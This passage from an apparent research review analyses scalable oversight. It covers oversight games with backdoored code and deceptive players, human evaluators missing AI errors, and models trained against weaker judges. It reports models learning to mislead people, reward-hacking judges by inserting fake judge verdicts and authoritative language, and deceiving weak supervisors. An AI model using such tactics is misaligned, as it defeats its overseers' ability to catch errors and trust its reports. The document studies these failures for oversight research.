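Success falls further as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues found that, in games other than Debate, it quickly approaches zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the other games' rates mostly because the judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 100, Debate scores 3.4. Its higher rate is therefore not evidence that debate is five times as reliable as the monitoring in Backdoor Code. A chain can't improve Debate's rate much if the debaters' line is flat, because an intermediate model is then just as hard to oversee as the final one, and extra steps would only add chances to fail.

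Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other three games, but this isn't true of Mafia. Suppose the group simply voted out a random player each day, after the Mafia member had removed a villager on the first night. The villagers would have a one-in-five chance of being right on the first day and, if they were wrong, a one-in-three chance on the second:

$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 47\%$$

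If the game started with a day instead, villagers who drew lots would win about 38% of the time. Both rates are far above the estimate of 13.5%. The estimate can be lower than chance because an Elo curve keeps falling toward zero as the skill gap grows, whereas villagers who drew lots would win just as often against a stronger opponent.

In Backdoor Code, guessing would do even better. The instructions tell the Guard to let clean programs through, but in the set-up Engels and colleagues describe, every program that reaches the Guard has a backdoor. A Guard that flagged everything would therefore never lose. Because the game measures misses and ignores false alarms, a model could get a high rating as a Guard just by flagging programs readily.

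The study also didn't test a 400-point gap between Houdini and Guard, because its strongest model was only 274 Arena points above its weakest. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The 10.0% estimate extends the lines past the strongest model tested and assumes that neither side reaches a plateau. The four percentages are therefore best read as worked examples of the method.

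Engels and colleagues have a larger use in mind for it. US regulators require a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour for aircraft, and nothing comparable exists for the control of AI systems. With more realistic games, the researchers hope to estimate *p*, the probability of losing control of a superhuman system on one occasion. If such occasions recur and the risk is the same each time, the number that pass before the total chance of losing control reaches one half is

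$$\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

This is about 69 occasions when *p* is 1%, and fewer than seven when *p* is 10%. A chain that usually succeeds could therefore be inadequate if a developer has to repeat it for every new system.

### Prompted deception and imperfect ratings

Engels and colleagues prompted the Houdinis in these games to deceive. A system trained against a particular overseer could learn its blind spots, as experiments that train a model against a weaker judge can show. The researchers considered training the Houdinis but couldn't do so for every model, because several were available only through their developers' services. Results from prompted models reflect willingness as well as skill. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out, and a model that plays reluctantly could get a low rating even if it is skilled.

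Chatbot Arena scores have two weaknesses as a measure of general ability. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that human votes are noisy and can favour longer or more flattering answers. They also found that a model's strength varies a lot from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of their models at chess and Werewolf but came eighth out of ten at poker. A single score can't predict both results, so two pairs of models with the same gap in general ability might have very different gaps at an oversight task.

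For Debate, general ability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that they could predict when a debate would help from how much better the critic was than the judge at recognising wrong answers, but not from the judge's raw ability. However, they tested only five pairs of models.

The overseers in all four games were models, which limits what the results can show about people. Chatbot Arena doesn't rate its human voters, so there is no way to place a person on the fitted lines or say what a 400-point gap between a person and a system would look like. A person might also catch different errors than a model would, since some of the models missed backdoors that were often obvious to humans.

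### What a chain takes for granted

Multiplying the chances at each step assumes that the steps are independent. If they aren't, the chain could succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the two-step example, each Guard succeeds 43% of the time, so the formula gives 18% for the chain. If the Guards always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 43% of the time. Shared blind spots, though usually bad for oversight, help here because they concentrate the failures in the same chains and leave more chains with none.

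A more serious assumption is that a model becomes trustworthy once its Guard has won. Catching the Mafia member in a party game doesn't make that player honest in the next round. A developer would have to use what the Guard found to correct the system, then confirm that the correction worked before letting the system oversee anything. The experiments tested only single games, so they don't show how often correcting a system this way would succeed.

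Oversight also depends on what each overseer can see. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues formally that adding judges can't help if each one sees only the previous judge's output. If the first judge gives the same report for a sound answer and a fabricated one, no later judge can tell them apart. This doesn't rule out nested oversight, because each Guard can examine the next system directly. But it would apply to a person who relied entirely on the last Guard's verdict. That person would need to see some of the underlying evidence to check the chain independently.

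Finally, the games assume that an overseer who detects a problem will respond well. In Backdoor Code, the Guard wins as soon as it flags the program. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) studied a sale in which the buyer still had to respond to any warning. One model tried to sell a used car to another while hiding that the transmission was failing and might cost about $6,000 to replace. A small third model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever it noticed concealment.

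The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but weaker buyers often couldn't respond to a warning with a fair counter-offer and still accepted exploitative deals. Buyers lacked information as well as skill, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the skill gap, but it does show that a weak overseer can lose even after someone else has detected the deception.

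## Experts and novices checking AI work

Researchers compare human evaluators by training, years of experience or self-rated ability, because there are no Elo ratings for people's skill at oversight. These measures are cruder, but they do show something of what expertise adds.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

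The best model in the original paper scored 39%, between the experts and the non-experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which tracks scores on 198 of the hardest questions, now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its overall index because the leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. The human and model figures aren't strictly comparable. The question writers picked those 198 questions partly because experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts hadn't, so human scores on them partly reflect that selection.

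GPQA tests answering questions rather than checking answers, but a rough calculation connects the two. Suppose a system answers 960 of 1,000 such questions correctly. An evaluator answers each question alone and flags every disagreement with the system. Assume that the evaluator's errors are independent of the system's and spread evenly over the three wrong options.

| Evaluator's own accuracy | Wrong answers flagged (of 40) | Right answers flagged (of 960) | Share of flags that are justified |
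|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (expert) | 35 | 336 | 10% |
| 34% (outsider) | 31 | 634 | 5% |

The expert's balanced accuracy is 77%, far above the outsider's 56%. But about nine in ten of the expert's flags are false alarms, and always taking the expert's answer over the system's would cut accuracy from 96% to 65%. The expert would catch fewer errors than the table suggests if the expert and the system both fell for the same tempting wrong option.

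### Knowing something the system doesn't

An expert's objection is most useful when it rests on knowledge the system lacks. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 study of oversight methods, reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods had seemed to succeed. It concluded that the human evaluators probably had knowledge the models lacked, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve.

Knowledge of where models tend to fail also goes out of date. In 2022, an evaluator who had noticed that language models were bad at arithmetic had good reason to distrust any answer that contained a long sum. With a current model, that rule would produce mostly false alarms.

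*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments in which the evaluators knew that the system was usually but not always right. The oversight methods gave no overall advantage. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A search can turn up support for a wrong answer as well as a right one, and someone who doesn't know the field may have trouble telling which they have found. The study recommends comparing any oversight method with deferring to the model. In the GPQA calculation, deference scores 96%, which an evaluator would find very hard to beat.

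### Python skill and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measures checking more directly. Thirty-six people each used an AI coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent delivered one correct program, one with an error that made the supplied checks fail, and one with a *silent defect* that the checks missed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

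One task involved a billing program that should have subtracted refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Entering those values takes very little programming skill, but choosing them requires thinking about what the program is for. Participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in this task and only 8% of those in the hardest task.

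Success rose with self-rated skill in Python:

| Python level | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The groups at either end were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Each person had two silent defects, and the beginners succeeded on 2 of 12 and the advanced programmers on 8 of 14. Python skill correlated modestly with success (0.34, *p* = 0.041). Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success, so knowing Python, rather than being used to the tool, seemed to help.

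Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each of the 71 attempts at a silent defect got. Participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 attempts, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, understood it in 30, and fixed the program in 26. Two more programs were fixed by other routes. In most of the remaining attempts, participants relied on the supplied checks, reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five attempts, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

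This looks like a mixture of the losses that Xu distinguishes. Some people may not have known enough Python to think of the right test, but others probably could have and didn't. The change between rounds supports the second explanation. Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs performed. Their Python can't have improved much in one session, and they didn't check more often. They went beyond the required checks in about 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second. Either their checks were better targeted or they understood the results better. One participant suspected a trap and looked harder after failing a task that had seemed to go well.

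Participants' suspicion after a visible failure may not last. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at most.

Participants' confidence didn't indicate how well they had done. They gave a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects that had a rating. Average confidence hardly changed after they saw their first-round results, and the less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident. An organisation therefore couldn't find the bad approvals by asking reviewers which ones they felt unsure about. Time spent was more informative, at 10.8 minutes for resolved defects and 5.8 for missed ones, although some of that difference must be the time it takes to fix a defect once found.

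Even experienced developers can rely too heavily on passing tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 13 of them with at least seven years of programming experience. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut misses defects that don't make a test fail. The researchers didn't measure detection rates. They expect less experienced developers to have a harder time, but they didn't interview a group of novices to test this.

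### A task that needs no expertise

People also miss errors in work that almost anyone could check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer, although the participants could easily have done the arithmetic themselves. They had to get through long, repetitive accounts of the agent's actions while two other tasks were running.

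The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had been reasonable, which may well have been true, since a reasonable process can still produce a wrong price.

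### Doctors with different amounts of experience

In medicine, researchers can compare skill levels more cleanly by showing the same wrong advice to junior and senior doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

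| Radiologist's experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in accuracy between the most and least experienced radiologists was less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestion was correct and about 26 points when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five members, but every group read the same images, so easier cases can't explain its advantage.

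A hospital could easily overlook what its senior staff contribute, because the better the AI system is, the less their advantage shows up in average accuracy, even if they still catch more than twice as many of its mistakes. In the experiment, the AI system was wrong 30% of the time, and the table implies an overall accuracy of 71% for the very experienced and 62% for the inexperienced. If the system were wrong only 2% of the time, the figures would be about 82% and 79%.

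Experts can be sceptical of AI advice without noticing which pieces of it are wrong. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who had less expertise in reading such images. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, and the other doctors didn't. Yet inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy whichever label it had.

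### Teachers checking an AI judge

People may also have to check an AI system that is itself checking something. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied this with *EduPanel*, an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were usable.

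The teachers disagreed with the planted wrong scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those two points off. These results are modest, since the researchers had chosen errors that could be detected from the video alone. The right score for a video is partly a matter of opinion, though, and the teachers agreed only moderately with one another before seeing the AI's scores.

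The teachers made their own ratings before seeing the AI's and rarely revised them afterwards, changing 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Leaving a rating alone was often the right response to a wrong AI score, although Dong and colleagues take the low revision rate as a sign that people can recognise a bad output without acting on it. The teachers failed to flag most of the planted errors, but only about 17% of their revisions on those errors moved towards the wrong score, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings.

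The teachers' results differed greatly from those of the radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image, whereas the teachers gave their own scores before seeing the AI's, much as Miller and colleagues proposed that a chess player choose a move before hearing from the oracle. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to order alone. Committing first also has a drawback, since people who keep their own answers miss good corrections. When the AI's scores were unaltered, seeing them reduced the teachers' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. Against references based only on the human ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

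One video placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but DNA replicates before meiosis begins. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge caught the mistake. The study calls its raters experts, and they did have degrees and teaching experience, but catching this error required a biologist's knowledge.

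### Staff grading work they could do better themselves

The best recent case for expert evaluators comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

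One of the failures shows why the graders' knowledge mattered. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who had run a few such experiments would see the 22% and check the settings, but a reader without that experience might find the conclusion interesting.

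Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but the staff's grading put Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points. The experts thus detected a difference that the index did not show, on open-ended work with no answer key.

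However, the staff could do these tasks better than the models, so their success doesn't show that they could oversee a system more skilled than they are. The test is likely to keep this limitation. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once models can do them, the staff will always be grading work they still do better than the models. No novices graded the same outputs, so there is no way to tell how much of the 17-point difference an outsider would have seen.

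### Whose skill varies, and whose errors

Only some of these studies compare evaluators of different skill, and they differ in where the errors came from.

| Study | Evaluators | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Three levels of Python skill | Planted |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Three levels of experience | Planted |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists and other doctors | Planted |
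| Dong and colleagues | Experienced teachers only | Planted |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (aquarium task) | Technology employees only | The agent's own |
| Hong and colleagues | Epoch staff only | The models' own |

The three studies that compare evaluators of different skill levels all use errors that researchers planted, and the two that use a system's own errors have only one kind of evaluator. Planting errors makes the comparison fair because everyone checks the same ones. But it also fixes how hard the errors are to see, so these studies can't show how well people catch errors as the system becomes more skilled.

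The results therefore can't show whether detection depends on the skill gap between evaluator and AI or on the evaluator's skill level alone. A test would need to show the same radiologists natural mistakes from a weak system and a strong one, on images of equal difficulty. The existing figures do count against the strong form of the claim for the people tested, because beginners in Python found some silent defects and couldn't have known which line to repair purely by guessing.

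### Knowing the subject and spotting a lie

Nobody defended the planted errors in these experiments, whereas a liar defended the bad moves in the chess games. Detecting lies is a separate skill from knowing the subject, and people are bad at it.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without special training or equipment. The judges recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, an average of 54%. People whose jobs involve catching liars, such as police officers, did no better than others.

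Adding more judges wouldn't solve this problem, even though an average accuracy of 54% suggests it would. Suppose 101 judges with these rates vote independently and the majority decides. They would recognise about 99% of truths but only 27% of lies, because each judge is slightly more likely than not to believe a given lie and majority voting amplifies that tendency.

These judges mostly had only the speaker to judge by. An evaluator who knows the subject can ignore the speaker and test the claim, as Alex did by concentrating on the chess moves. This is a large advantage with AI systems, because their written answers come with no face or voice to read, and training on human approval can make their wrong answers more convincing even if the system doesn't intend to lie. Skill at lie detection would matter most when the evaluator can't follow the work at all and has to decide whom to believe.

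Even there, a lie detector would help only with lies. It would have missed the mistake in the meiosis video if the narrator believed that DNA replicates during the first stage. A biologist would have caught the mistake whether or not the narrator was lying.

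## Training a system against a weaker judge

Most of the experiments so far did not change the AI system after an evaluator judged its work. In training, each verdict changes the system, which also changes the errors the evaluator sees next.

### How training finds a judge's blind spots

Training against a judge repeats three steps. The model writes several answers to a problem. The judge scores each one without an answer key. The training algorithm then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. After thousands of repetitions, the model has learned to produce whatever the judge rewards, including both correct answers and any errors the judge accepts.

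A small model with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, 45% contain an obvious error, and 5% contain an error the judge can't see. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 20% of those with obvious errors and all of those with hidden errors. In each round, each kind of answer grows or shrinks according to how often the judge accepts it:

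$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{acceptance rate of this kind}}{\text{average acceptance rate}}$$

| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious error | Hidden error | Share of all answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 59% | 28% |
| 3 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 91% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 92% | 100% |
| 30 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

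Training helps a lot at first, because most of the errors are obvious and the judge usually rejects them. After that, most of the errors are hidden. The judge's approval rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the judge's scores would think the system was still improving. The judge's miss rate goes from 28% to nearly 100%, although the judge never changes.

Answers with hidden errors come to dominate here because the judge rejects a tenth of the correct answers and none of the answers with hidden errors. If it accepted both kinds equally often, correct answers would stay ten times as common and accuracy would settle at about 91%. Training therefore doesn't always make the errors a judge misses much more common. It does when the judge favors some wrong answers over correct ones, or when the model can't produce correct answers.

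### People judging a model trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Having people score every answer during training would have been too expensive, so they used automatic substitutes. For questions about long stories, they used one reward model that imitated people's ratings of such answers and another they trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming problems, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

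People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could refer to the story. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

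| Task and training reward | Misses before training | Misses after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators tried just as hard after training as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training.

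Before training, the model's wrong arguments sometimes contradicted themselves, for example by defending answer A at the start and B at the end. After training, they were more consistent, and people found the invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. In one example, evaluators could easily find the error in the earlier version's program, which passed 58% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's program passed only 27% of those tests, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

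This is evidence that training can make errors harder for people to catch, but we can learn little from it about the skill gap. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the evaluators were short of time. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

Later work has weakened the evidence for this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story. The model being trained was given only a shortened version, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. It could rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't recognize correct answers, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments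 sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task using the Chatbot Arena reward, with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no judge hacking. When they trained the newer model without the full stories, it learned very little, but the hacking still didn't return. The missing stories therefore explain why the original model didn't learn to answer the questions, but they may not fully explain the hacking.

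Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had deliberately limited the evaluators' information, because real evaluators can't check everything either. The original paper hadn't mentioned this. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and only partly checked the programming task, where they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

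The human measurements still show that a model trained to satisfy a badly informed judge can also mislead people who have the facts but little time. They don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related change after training on human feedback. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, but on one of the paper's benchmarks the model also made more unverified claims and misled more often with technically true statements.

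### A model that overtakes its judge

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge saw the same problems as the model being trained, so missing information is much less likely to explain its mistakes. The model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not learn during the experiment. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour.

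The researchers tracked the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts are always right and 0 when they are unrelated to the truth. When the model trained alone against the judge, the coefficient fell steadily. As in the invented example above, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answers instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

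Some of the model's tricks were unrelated to mathematics. It began inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

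A person would probably notice a solution that includes a fake verdict from the judge, even if they couldn't follow the mathematics. The judge also accepted unjustified steps, which take more mathematical skill to catch. The hacking in this experiment therefore exploited the judge's gullibility as well as any lack of mathematical skill.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model learned both to solve problems and to argue that solutions were wrong, and the critic's reward was whatever share of the votes the solver lost. This debate training raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, which recovers about 45% of the difference between the judge's reward and the true answers:

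$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The gain of two percentage points matters less than accuracy staying near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't know when to stop training.

The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solver hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, though the weakened judge still did worse than the standard judge with a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to that level, but gave no advantage with the standard judge. With the weakened judge, the critic often argued badly, making up quotations or accusing the solver of misreading the problem.

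Adding a critic also creates a second party that can hack the judge. In early trials, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

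When the judge saw two solutions and was asked which was better, the model hacked the set-up faster than it had hacked the original one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Developers often collect human feedback through the same kind of comparison, but people may not share this judge's preferences.

Instructions had less effect than rewards. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overcame the instruction and accuracy reached a similar peak. They also told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because its reward depended on winning. In a separate test with the true answers as rewards, the critic learned to recognise correct solutions well but made only slow progress at convincing the weaker judge.

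It is unclear whether the skill gap or the judge's own skill level caused the hacking, since weakening the judge lowers its level and widens the gap at the same time. In the main run, the judge's level stayed fixed while the model improved and hacked it more, which fits the gap explanation. But the model had also had more time to find what the judge would accept, and in the invented example, repetition alone was enough to make hidden errors dominant.

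### Wang's crossed experiment

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tests the gap explanation against what Wang calls the judge account, which is close to the level explanation. Wang trained two models of different sizes against several of the same judges (a *crossed* design), so some pairings have similar gaps but different judges.

The two models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which at the start solved 33% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They saw the problem and the solution, and answered only yes or no. Wang measured how much of the room for additional misses the trained model had used up. If *m* is the judge's current miss rate and *m*₀ its miss rate before training, the fooled fraction is

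$$h = \frac{m - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge missed 22% of the larger model's wrong answers before training and 54% late in training, so *h* was about 41%.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance. In each, the judge with the greater size advantage over the trained model was the smaller of the two judges:

| Trained model | Qwen judge | Judge's size advantage | Training steps until *h* reached 50% |
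|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6.3 times | 26 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.9 times | 90 |
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 times | 19 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.0 times | 37 |

The judge with a 6.3-fold advantage reached the threshold 3.5 times sooner than the judge with a 4.9-fold advantage. With a threshold of 30% it was 2.6 times sooner, which may be the fairer figure because the 7-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction levelled off near 40%. In the other comparison, the judge with the greater advantage also reached the threshold sooner. If the gap determined how quickly a judge is fooled, the judge with the greater advantage should have taken at least as long. Both results fit the level explanation, since the larger judge took longer each time.

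Wang also compared how deeply the trained models eventually fooled each judge. Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Better judges tended to be fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation between judge quality and depth of −0.69 across all 12 pairings (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the gap and depth was only −0.30, with an interval that included zero.

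However, 12 pairings weren't enough to show that these two correlations really differ. One reason is how closely the measures are related. Wang defined the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

where accuracy is the trained model's share of correct answers at the start. The last term is the same for every judge paired with a given trained model, so within each model's pairings the gap ranks the judges exactly as AUC does. Only differences between the two trained models can tell the measures apart.

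AUC depends partly on the judge's level and partly on how hard the model's errors are to see, which is what the gap explanation is about. All four judges that Wang paired with both models had a lower AUC on the larger model's answers. For the smallest judge, it fell from 74.0% to 67.7%.

Comparing the two trained models under the same judge avoids this problem. The table shows the average fooled fraction late in training:

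| Judge | Trained model with 0.5 billion parameters | Trained model with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 98% | 97% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 82% | 65% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 37% | 41% |

The larger model solved nearly twice as many problems, but it was only slightly better at fooling one of the four judges and no better at fooling the other three. Changing the judge made a much bigger difference than changing the model. This is the experiment's most direct evidence against the skill-gap explanation, at least for judges that start with an advantage.

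Humans overseeing superhuman systems would be less capable than the systems they evaluate, and Wang barely tested that case. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the model's 61%. Its fooled fraction reached 30% after 18 steps, compared with 17 steps for a judge the same size as the model. The model eventually fooled both judges almost completely, so the smaller one could not do noticeably worse. The smaller judge also came from a different generation of Qwen models.

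The judges were also less capable than they could have been, because they had to answer without reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31. A judge that could write out the sum might have caught the error. A judge's size also didn't reliably predict its quality. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, had late fooled fractions of 37%, 67% and 85% against the same model.

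Wang's summary of earlier research includes mixed results on whether more capable models exploit a flawed reward more. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that larger reward models were harder to exploit, and that a 6-billion-parameter model exploited them about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents can exploit a badly specified reward more, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. If such a change happens only once a model is much more capable than its judge, Wang's two small models wouldn't have shown it.

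### Errors where the supervisor is unsure

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling its training examples, which researchers call *weak-to-strong* training. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether the stronger model would behave well where its supervisor was knowledgeable and badly elsewhere.

They trained models to prefer harmless responses, using a weaker model's labels, and then added a conflicting goal such as helpfulness. The conflict made the strong model get some cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. They then calculated

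$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{new errors on cases that only the strong model knows}}{\text{all new errors}}$$

In the first set of experiments, the score was around 0.2 or higher, and sometimes above 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest model. It fell when the supervisor improved and rose when the strong model improved, even if the supervisor stayed the same, so it appears to depend on the gap in ability between the two.

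But the score would rise with the gap even if the strong model's errors were random. Suppose only the strong model knows the answer in 30% of cases. If its new errors fell evenly across all cases, the score would be 0.3. A wider gap increases the share of these cases, which would raise the score. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor, GPT-2-XL, and found that the score grew faster than the share of these cases. They concluded that stronger models were probably more inclined to deceive.

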